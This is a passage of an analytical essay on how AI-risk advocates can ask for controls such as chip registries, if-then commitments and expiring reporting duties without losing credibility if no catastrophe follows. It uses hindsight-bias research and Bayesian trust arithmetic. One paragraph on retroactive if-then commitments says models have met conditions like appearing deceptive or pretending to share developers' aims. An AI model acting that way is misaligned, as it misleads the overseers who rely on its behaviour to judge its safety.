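The survey dates from 2024, so it can't show whether researchers changed their minds after GPT-5 or the incidents of 2026. Alexander supposes the numbers would be higher today. The July letter is consistent with that, but its signatories came from a few companies and chose to sign.

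Some technical critics have not changed their minds. Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and computer security, still accuses the field of crying wolf. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) calls Coxon's warning about the next few years an absurd fantasy. He also defends Coxon against people who lied about Coxon's career, and he thinks AI poses many real risks. Other critics have partly changed their minds, but reluctantly. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader admitted to not wanting "to take the ego hit" of having been wrong to doubt AI safety. The reader still questioned whether the movement had achieved anything, and pointed out that films such as *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous AI famous decades earlier.

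### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

In 2025 the charge of crying wolf came mainly from people who wanted less regulation. Since Coxon's resignation, some of the loudest accusers have been people who want more regulation and say that AI companies promote stories about extinction for their own benefit.

One version of the accusation is that the warnings are advertising. Talk of extinction implies that a product is extraordinarily powerful, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such talk can help sell it. Another version is that the warnings are a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leads people to overlook data centres and the use of AI in war while executives grow rich. A third is that the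 warnings serve regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain rules that only they can afford to follow.

Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has controlled the whole debate. He says journalists assume that the people who build AI must understand its dangers best, so they seldom ask where the claims come from. His complaint is about who gets to define the problem, and it doesn't depend on any prediction having failed.

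Ioan Marc Jones accuses the tech industry of failed predictions in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Jones lists Bill Gates's promise that spam would disappear by 2006, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Elon Musk's plan to put a man on Mars, and uses them to explain why people no longer know what to believe about AI. These were sales promises by executives, and AI safety advocates made none of them. But as in Tirole's model, the public fills the gaps in one person's record with what it remembers about others, and here those others include the companies that advocates want to regulate.

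Jones still sees a serious risk that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and he wants stronger rules. If an advocate asked him to support a reporting duty, he might well agree, provided an AI company had not written it.

Alexander's reply, published in October 2026, calls all these suspicions "clearly false". His first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the survey were academics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, both began warning about it in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions at Anthropic to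 speak.

Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was not working in technology when he debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept coming back to how OpenAI could raise more money. Alexander adds that calling a product deadly would be a very stupid way to sell it.

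This is a strong answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, but a weaker one to Serazio, who says only that the warnings can double as a sales pitch. Amodei can sincerely fear superintelligence while his warnings also impress investors, and a company that sincerely wants regulation can still draft it to suit itself. The history Alexander tells also gives sceptics reason to wonder about Brockman, who nine years later put his name to a proposal for limits.

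The suspicion can do harm even when it is mistaken, because officials and voters respond to what they believe about the motives behind a warning. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. For now this distrust seems to increase support for controls, since people who don't trust a company want someone else to check its work. Advocates would suffer more damage if people came to see them as part of the industry, and some of them work for it or take its founders' money. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

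## Choosing and presenting a control so that a mistake costs less trust

Advocates choose which control to ask for and what reasons to give, though not what AI executives say or how much super PACs spend. Their choices affect both the premium and how far the response rate falls if nothing happens. Most of the choices that protect credibility also reduce protection against the danger.

### Starting with cheap and useful measures

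The safest controls for advocates to request are those that would be useful even without a catastrophe. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett recommends several such measures, under which governments would locate existing AI chips, require new chips to confirm their location, and make developers report dangerous abilities, incidents and chip stocks. Barnett expects these measures to cost relatively little today, and they would not halt AI development. Chips that confirm their location would also help officials catch smugglers, which the US already wants to do because of its rivalry with China. If ten years passed without a catastrophe, officials would probably remember a registry of chip locations as something they had used.

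Measures that burden developers less are also easier to get adopted. Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he concludes from policy discussions that officials care enormously about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without slowing down. Governments therefore find it much easier to require what developers already do.

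Up to a point, better security adds little burden, because companies already have commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Keeping out the most capable governments is much harder. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that calls this standard "currently not possible", and Karnofsky thinks no company could reach it within two years without pausing development or doing something equally drastic. An advocate who asks for "strong security" may unknowingly be asking for a pause if they don't say which thieves it must stop.

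A reporting duty prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the reports. Opponents may also suspect that it is only a first step, as they could with SB 1047. Anthropic plans to publish a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as the risk grows. Advocates could do the same, and say which policy they want now and what would justify the next. Opponents would attack the strictest policy, but they could not accuse advocates of hiding it.

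### If-then commitments

A strict control is much less burdensome if it applies only once a model is dangerous. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain ability, it must have certain safeguards, and its developer must delay it until the safeguards are ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

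Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire, an ability that triggers safeguards, is a model's ability to coach someone through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and a chance of success above 10% might be enough to count. Once a model had this ability, its developer could offer it only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to get such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) later proposed six abilities that might deserve such preparation.

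Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to make real weapons with and without the model's help. Evaluators could give volunteers similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but in 2024 most tests were much simpler, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing one doesn't show that it is close. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards start when tests suggest the ability is near.

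People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of companies beyond testing until a model comes near the tripwire.

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 around such commitments, but when a model came near the tripwire, nobody could tell whether it had crossed. In May 2025 the company turned on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. By February 2026, despite supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Because it was unsure itself, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. That month it adopted a new policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

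Karnofsky expects companies to stay in this grey zone for a long time, and thinks most people would regard a company that slowed down alone as crying wolf. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed the next line, because crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to slow down alone, with little benefit to the public. He does not think the company judged unreasonably.

Much of this trouble arose because one company had bound only itself. A law could bind its domestic rivals too, and outside evaluators would have less reason than the company to ignore worrying results, though the tests would still be ambiguous. The commitments also had benefits. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic built better defences against misuse because of them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. An if-then rule protects an advocate's reputation well if models stay far from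 the tripwire, but much less well if companies spend years paying for safeguards that nobody can show to be necessary.

### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable thresholds

If a permanent rule proves unnecessary, someone has to persuade legislators to repeal it, and until then critics can point to a new cost every year. A rule with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters persuade legislators to renew it.

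The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, combines an expiry date with yearly reviews. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress and would update the recommendations every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, calls the bill "an exciting step", so a temporary programme can appeal even to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

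The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions, so the programme could succeed by finding that models were safe. Advocates who justify a control only as a way to prevent disaster have no such success to point to if no disaster occurs.

The bill's threshold is a weakness because it could become outdated. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 3.6 × 10^20 after seven years, so Congress would have to act repeatedly to keep up.

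*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, which sets the threshold of 10^25 operations, requires the European Commission to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators may need to replace the metric itself.

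If a regulator can adjust the threshold, advocates don't have to go back to legislators every time algorithms improve. They should ask that the regulator be able to raise the threshold as well as lower it, because otherwise companies will reasonably expect the rules only to tighten. But a regulator under political pressure may raise the threshold for bad reasons, and companies will find it harder to plan when the threshold can change.

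### Conditions for repeal and a stated probability

Advocates who publish their conditions for supporting repeal, such as those listed earlier, make a promise that critics can hold them to. Sceptics can also say what would change their minds. According to a participant in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a forum discussion, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. But people could argue for a long time about what "fairly general-purpose" means. A promise with a deadline can also embarrass an advocate who was right about a danger that arrives a year late.

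In the laboratory games described earlier, people kept more trust in forecasts that came with probabilities. A useful forecast also names the harm and the period, such as a 5% chance that, within three years, an AI incident will kill more than 50 people. Calling the control a precaution makes it harder for critics to treat it as a failed forecast.

This protection wears off with repetition, and it should. If an advocate could repeat the same 5% estimate forever without losing trust, nobody could test it. Suppose an official who is 50% confident that an advocate is calibrated hears ten such warnings in succession, each followed by three years without incident. The official's confidence should fall to about 37%.

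People forget the estimate behind a law, so advocates should try to get legislators to state it, or at least the law's precautionary purpose, in the bill's opening section.

### Retracting openly

Many people understood Anthropic's 2023 policy as a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment. Another cited Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments as evidence that he had changed his position. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if it would be dangerous.

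In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky had warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing, and had suggested escape clauses, but critics evidently remembered the commitments better than these caveats.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

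Anthropic's retraction gave it more freedom, so people had a reason to doubt its motives. But an advocate who withdraws support for a cap gives up something they wanted, which should make the retraction easier to believe. A retraction will also look better if it comes early. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic might have sent a much worse signal if it had waited until its commitments were about to bind. Even an early retraction may anger allies, and opponents will quote it.

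### Two versions of one request

Suppose two advocates are worried about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One asks for a permanent ban on training any more of them, and says that without one they are certain to cause a catastrophe within three years. The other puts the chance at 5%, and asks for a three-year duty to report such training runs and their test results. Under the second proposal, if outside evaluators find that a model is close to being able to attack a power grid unaided, its developer may not release it until the regulator approves the safeguards.

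The table shows how each request would look if the government had granted it and three years had passed quietly.

| | Permanent cap, disaster certain | Three-year duty, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| What companies lost | Everything useful the forbidden models would have done | Mostly staff time and the cost of tests |
| How the outcome fits the forecast | It contradicts the forecast unless the cap prevented the disaster | The forecast made a quiet outcome 95% likely |
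| An official's confidence that the advocate is calibrated, starting at 50%, if the control made no difference | 0% | Just under 49% |
| What officials have learned | Little about larger models, because nobody trained them | Three years of test results |
| What happens next | The cap stays until its opponents win repeal | The duty lapses unless its supporters win renewal |

The first advocate can say that the cap worked, and may be right, but nobody can check. The second can show officials the test results. If no model came near the trigger, that advocate can let the duty lapse without embarrassment. If several did, officials can judge the case for renewal from the results instead of relying on the advocate's word.

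But the reporting duty would have prevented less if the danger had been real. The earlier formula shows how much this matters. As before, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, and the next warning has a 10% chance of being right. The cap costs $20 billion, prevents the whole loss, and lowers the response rate by 0.4 if it looks needless. The duty costs $0.1 billion, prevents a fifth of the loss, and lowers the response rate by 0.02.

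| Real chance of catastrophe | Net benefit of the cap | Net benefit of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8 | 8 |
| 7% | 13 | 12 |
| 20% | 148 | 38 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

On these numbers, the reporting duty is the better request if the chance is 5%, and the cap is better if the chance is above about 7%. Someone who believes the chance is 20% should therefore not ask for the duty just to look reasonable.

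Presentation matters even if the control stays the same. If the first advocate had put the chance at 5% and called the cap a precaution, the response rate might have fallen by only 0.2. The cap's net benefit would then have been 11, slightly more than the duty's. All these sums apply only if the government agrees to the request, which is much less likely for a cap.

### Whether careful language persuades politicians

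Some advocates think careful wording does more harm than good. In the discussion of the 2025 search for failed predictions, one reader argued that it is very hard to get urgent political action if every statement stresses uncertainty. The reader thought overconfidence mainly loses the trust of technical experts, while the public and policymakers are the people who matter now. The advocate who ran the search replied that advocates will inevitably seem to cry wolf sometimes, but that hedging makes it harder for opponents to exploit those incidents.

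Some evidence supports the reader's view. Climate forecasts that mentioned uncertainty got less attention, and ControlAI won the support of more than a hundred British lawmakers while talking openly about extinction. But David Sacks, a policymaker in the White House, used the advocates' supposedly failed predictions against them. No study cited here tests whether legislators respond better to a stated 5% chance or to a claim of certainty.

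Advocates can be blunt about the harm without exaggerating its probability. It is alarming to say that AI has a one in twenty chance of killing thousands of people within three years, but it is honest if the advocate believes it. An advocate who believes the chance is 50% should say so, because understating it to seem moderate is also poor calibration.

Vagueness about the harm itself is harder to defend. A campaigner who runs a think tank describes how about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, made a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter. The campaigner warns that if officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. A chip registry adopted this way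 might not survive the first round of budget cuts.

### What governments may lose by waiting

A trigger protects credibility by postponing the strictest measures, but they may no longer work by the time it is met. Barnett makes this argument in detail in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), which describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers four of them reversible, such as the growth of AI companies' political influence, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. Barnett considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

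Such a model is a particular problem for if-then rules, because evaluators usually discover an ability by testing a model that already exists. A trigger that fires only after training comes too late for the easiest time to act. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett concludes that a government might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

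Karnofsky's buffer is a partial answer, because safeguards begun early may be ready before anyone builds the dangerous model. But a wider buffer produces more false alarms. Better tests would help with both problems, but they take time. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its laboratory studies ended.

Developers may also ignore a trigger when it fires. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists rules that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a pause if an AI system seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since met all or nearly all of these conditions, and development has continued. The list was written with hindsight, so it is weak evidence that people in 2020 would have chosen those conditions, but it does show why a trigger needs legal force.

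Barnett's argument is strongest for tracking chips, because governments would struggle to find them once they had spread. Waiting for a trigger before building a registry would therefore be a mistake, even for an advocate who worries a great deal about credibility. The case for an immediate cap is weaker, since a government that had tracked the chips could still impose one later. But algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, and no registry can reverse that. Someone who thinks this is the main danger has good reason to want limits before any trigger is met, but has to accept the greater risk to their reputation.

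### Temporary rules that become permanent

Opponents may not believe that a control will end on its expiry date. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 expanded the American government's surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. A company that remembers this may fight a three-year reporting duty as hard as a permanent one.

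A rule can also expire too soon. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the median dates that three *AI 2027* writers gave in November 2025 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. A three-year duty adopted at the end of 2026 would lapse before any of those dates.

Advocates could ask for a duty that lapses unless published tests show models have moved closer to the trigger. Legislators might still renew it for bad reasons. The advocates would then have to oppose the renewal in public. Otherwise, critics would be right to say the expiry date had been a trick.

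Permanent laws can also change quickly. In July 2026, about two years after adopting its AI Act, the EU amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to simplify how the law takes effect. Scheduled reviews may therefore protect credibility almost as well as an expiry date, with less risk that a useful rule will lapse by default.

### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, for example by repairing software flaws faster and improving disease surveillance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

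The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against restriction on the grounds that efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle. They rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. According to Downes, a technology commentator, Kapoor also objects that extraordinary interventions restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal process of government.

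Resilience measures appeal to anyone worried about credibility. Disease surveillance, for example, is useful in every flu season, so a decade without an AI catastrophe would not make it look needless. It also keeps working when better algorithms make a compute threshold obsolete. But governments can neglect it as easily as any other precaution, as France did with its mask stockpile.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires action from many more people. A compute control needs a few companies to cooperate, while resilience may need hospitals, power companies and thousands of software firms to act. They blame a slow, rigid federal government for part of the delay, and warn that neglecting resilience will force governments to adopt more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

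The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagrees about how capable AI will become. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin a cycle of improving itself, and that the resulting models will overturn any argument about what AI cannot do. If that is right, defences built against people using AI may fail against AI far more capable than the defenders. Resilience is also no help after a catastrophe that nobody survives. These are good reasons not to rely on resilience alone, but they don't make it a bad investment.

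In a joint essay in Asterisk, authors from both camps support mandatory transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that wider use of AI may help defenders prepare. An advocate who starts with these measures can cite support from some of the people most likely to call a cap a false alarm.

### Expecting danger soon or late

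Someone who expects catastrophe within three years has less reason to save credibility for later warnings, because if they are right, they may have few left to give. They should ask for chip tracking and monitoring at once, for triggers with a wide buffer, and for a cap if they think the danger likely enough to justify one. They would lose little by accepting a five-year expiry date, because it covers the whole period they are worried about. They should also make clear that the forecast is their own, since other advocates will share the embarrassment if it fails.

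Someone who expects the danger in twenty years needs officials to keep listening until then. Resilience, reporting duties and if-then rules suit them best, because these either impose little burden while AI is still fairly safe or are useful anyway. A fixed compute threshold would be obsolete long before they needed it, so they should want one that a regulator can move. They should prefer scheduled reviews to short expiry dates, which would force them to win the same argument again every few years. They also have reason to support chip tracking now, because chips may be much harder to find by the time the danger arrives.

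Many advocates are unsure how soon to expect the danger. For them, an if-then rule backed by a chip registry is probably the best choice, provided that someone other than the developer or the advocate decides whether the trigger has been met.

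## Judging the decision fairly after nothing has happened

Suppose a government caps AI training on an advocate's advice and the next ten years pass without a disaster. That can be a good reason to trust the advocate less, although people also judge past decisions unfairly once they know how things turned out. If critics call the cap a waste, the advocate is only partly right to reply that judging any precaution in hindsight is unfair, and that nobody calls fire insurance a waste just because the house didn't burn down.

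### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after something has happened, how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. Some read no ending, while others read one of four endings, three of them false. All then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the rest of the account. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading an ending raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 such comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, students who tried to answer as if they did not know the ending still overestimated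 what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat that second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures. In one failure, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found only a small effect that could have been chance. The summaries of the two failures share an almost identical sentence, so they may describe the same data. But the evidence for the bias doesn't depend on this one experiment. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, report more than 800 papers on it.

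Fischhoff also found that unlikely endings changed students' estimates the most. If people react to AI the same way, a catastrophe would distort their memory of the warnings more than a quiet decade would, since anyone who warned of a 5% chance of catastrophe already thought a quiet decade much more likely. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) shows how large the distortion can be after an accident. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of people in the experiment who did not know what would happen thought a city should pay staff to tend a bridge through the winter in case of high water, while 57% of those who knew that an accident had followed thought the city should have paid.

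Outcome bias is a separate mistake, which people make even when they know exactly what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would raise a man's life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case with 692 people who each saw only one ending. The effect was larger and again appeared among people who said outcomes should not count.

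Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to an advocate's situation, because it tested whether people would rely on the same person again. They asked 111 students, all taking a decision-making course that Baron taught, to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards. The student and the classmate would both win $20 if the card drawn was red. After two losses, 20 of 55 students became less willing to let the classmate choose again, compared with 1 of 56 after two wins.

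These results mostly concern people who took a risk and were unlucky. A government that caps training and then sees no disaster for a decade is more like someone who played safe and later learns that the gamble would have paid off. Baron and Hershey also tested this kind of case. In one example, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option changed the ratings about half as much as the result of the chosen one. The students were therefore unfair to people whose caution proved unnecessary, but less unfair than they were to people who gambled and lost.

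### Households that drop flood insurance

Even people who buy real insurance sometimes regret it when they have no losses. Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues (2018) write in *Insuring against catastrophic risks* that "the best return on an insurance policy is no return at all". Yet Kunreuther (2018), in *Reauthorizing the National Flood Insurance Program*, describes a tendency among American homeowners to cancel their flood insurance after a few years without a claim, even though those years have not made their houses safer. *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012), which Kunreuther co-wrote, found that half of new policies lasted no more than two to four years.

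Their own experiment gives this explanation only weak support. They had 1,346 people in Florida play a ten-round game in which each imagined owning a house, with a 1 in 25 chance of $50,000 in hurricane damage every round. Almost a third bought or dropped insurance at least once. Most of the uninsured players who were very unhappy after a loss bought insurance for the next round, but only a few insured players dropped theirs after several rounds without damage. Paying for insurance in a round without damage made players slightly less happy but did not affect whether they switched.

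Homeowners also cancel flood insurance for other reasons. Marketplace's *Lots of homeowners are dropping flood insurance, study shows* (2021) reports that 28% of people with a federal flood policy in 2014 had none in 2019, but the figure does not show why. Some may have paid off the mortgage that required the insurance. People who had made large claims let their policies lapse sooner than others, whereas if regret over paying through quiet years were the cause, they should have kept them longer.

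Price affects whether households keep flood insurance. Frank (2025) reports in *Homeowners drop flood insurance as FEMA rates rise* that nearly a quarter of a million households have dropped cover since the government began raising premiums four years earlier. Up to 13% of the households facing the steepest increases left (Carrier Management, 2025). Collier, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that about a quarter of a heavily subsidised group cancelled after an earlier rise, although the insurance still cost less than a fair rate. Those cancellations closely followed periods of bad press. A decade without incident may therefore do less damage to a compute control than companies that resent its cost and run advertisements about it.

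### Ninety-nine false alarms

The AI researcher Katja Grace defends people who give warnings in a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. This is the cost-loss rule again, with a threshold of 1%. Grace thinks people now treat a single unfulfilled warning as shameful, so anyone who sees a real risk from AI may be afraid to mention it. Several people had asked Grace whether the field cried wolf over an early GPT model. Grace probably told them it had not, and later decided this was a mistake, because that answer implies that even one false alarm would have been a disgrace.

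The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the loss of trust, which lowers the number of false alarms worth accepting. Accepting many false alarms also sounds more reasonable for protecting sheep than for capping compute. In the illustrative case used earlier, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion and a control $20 billion. By Grace's reasoning, a government should accept 49 needless controls, at a total cost of $980 billion, for each one that prevents a catastrophe. A legislature that had already approved 49 needless controls would be unlikely to approve another.

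Grace also notes that someone who warns of unlikely dangers should usually see nothing happen, but an alarmist could use that to excuse any number of false alarms. Grace proposes collecting detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

### Where the comparison with insurance fails

A homeowner who already knows the risk learns very little from a quiet year. The Florida players knew it was 1 in 25, and real homeowners have flood maps, but nobody has a table of past AI catastrophes from which to work out a premium. Baron and Hershey explain the difference with playing cards. Someone drawing from an ordinary deck already knows how many red cards it contains, but if the deck is unknown, every card drawn gives a little evidence of the number. AI is more like the unknown deck, so each quiet year is some evidence about the risk.

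Even flood risk estimates are disputed. After Congress voted in 2012 to make flood insurance premiums reflect the risk, many homeowners objected that the flood maps were inaccurate, and in 2014 Congress slowed or stopped many of the increases. A compute cap has no such map to check, and the risk estimate often comes from the people who want the cap. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims, whereas an advocate who overestimates one loses only credibility. If nobody may ever count a decade without a disaster against the advocate, exaggeration carries no penalty. Baron and Hershey accept that judging a decision by its result can be reasonable when the judge can't see what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead.

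Companies and their customers have to pay for a training cap whether they want it or not, so they can fairly ask whether it was worth the price. Calling the cap insurance doesn't answer that question, because some insurance costs more than it is worth.

After a quiet decade, a careful forecaster and a crank can both say they were only recommending insurance, so the excuse doesn't help an official tell them apart. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that learning what happened should often change our view of the earlier evidence. We seldom know everything people knew at the time, and we may have misjudged how strongly their evidence pointed to the outcome. By the same reasoning, a quiet decade is some sign that the evidence of danger was weaker than it looked.

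In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Mikkel Gerken replies to Hedden that psychologists often recognise these points already. Baron and Hershey certainly did, since they gave their students all the relevant facts and still found a bias. But an official reviewing a compute cap will never have all of them, so Hedden's argument applies more strongly to that review than to the laboratory. The legal scholar Maggie Wittlin proposes in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts count a bad result as evidence of a bad decision to the extent that bad decisions produce such results more often than good ones do.

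### How far trust should fall

Wittlin's test comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose 2,000 advocates each warn of a 10% chance of catastrophe within the next few years. Half are calibrated, so the true risk is 10%. The other half give the same warning when the true risk is only 0.1%. An official who meets one of them can't tell which group the advocate belongs to, and so is 50% confident that the advocate is calibrated.

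The period then ends quietly, as it will for about 900 of the 1,000 calibrated advocates and 999 of the others. Of the 1,899 advocates whose warnings came to nothing, 900 are calibrated, so the official's trust should fall from 50% to 47%.

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the outcome = odds before × (chance of that outcome if the advocate is calibrated ÷ chance of it if not)

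Even odds are 1, so the official's new odds are 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.999), or about 0.90, which is again a probability of 47%. The table applies the rule to other records.

| Warnings, all followed by a quiet outcome | Chance of this if the advocate is calibrated | Chance of this if the true risk is 0.1% each time | Trust afterwards, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10% warning | 90% | 99.9% | 47% |
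| One 90% warning | 10% | 99.9% | 9% |
| Ten independent 10% warnings | 35% | 99% | 26% |
| Ninety-nine independent 1% warnings | 37% | 91% | 29% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

An advocate who said 90% can't defend the controls as insurance, because the forecast itself made a quiet outcome very unlikely. If nothing happens, an official who was 90% confident in that advocate should become only about 47% confident. The ninety-nine warnings that Grace would allow are much harder to judge. Even if all of them came to nothing, an official should still think the advocate had nearly a one in three chance of being calibrated. A single catastrophe would be far more informative, and if it followed a 10% warning, trust should rise from 50% to 99%.

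Trust should fall by less if repeated warnings are not independent, as when ten yearly warnings all depend on one idea.

The control may also be part of the reason nothing happened. If it removed nine-tenths of the risk, the chance of harm falls from 10% to 1% for a calibrated advocate and from 0.1% to 0.01% for the other advocate. Trust then falls only from 50% to about 49.75%, and it would take about ten such outcomes to lower it as much as one would without the control. Because of the preparedness paradox, the official will seldom know how much the control reduced the risk. An official who thinks the control is equally likely to have removed nine-tenths of the risk or none of it should end up with about 48.6% trust.

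Whether officials believe the control worked hardly matters for an advocate who gave a 10% warning. For one who gave a 90% warning, trust would fall to 48% if officials believe it worked and to 9% if they don't. The advocates who sounded most certain therefore have the most to gain from claiming that the control worked, so officials should ask them for the most evidence.

### A good purchase on the advice of a doubtful forecaster

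The government may have been right to buy the control even though its adviser deserves less trust afterwards. At even odds between the two kinds of advocate, the official's best estimate of the risk was about 5%. With the earlier figures, that gives an expected loss of about $50 billion, so a fully effective control was worth buying for $20 billion, even after allowing for some loss of trust. If the advocate had exaggerated, the expected loss was only $1 billion and the government paid twenty times what the protection was worth, but the official could not have known that when deciding.

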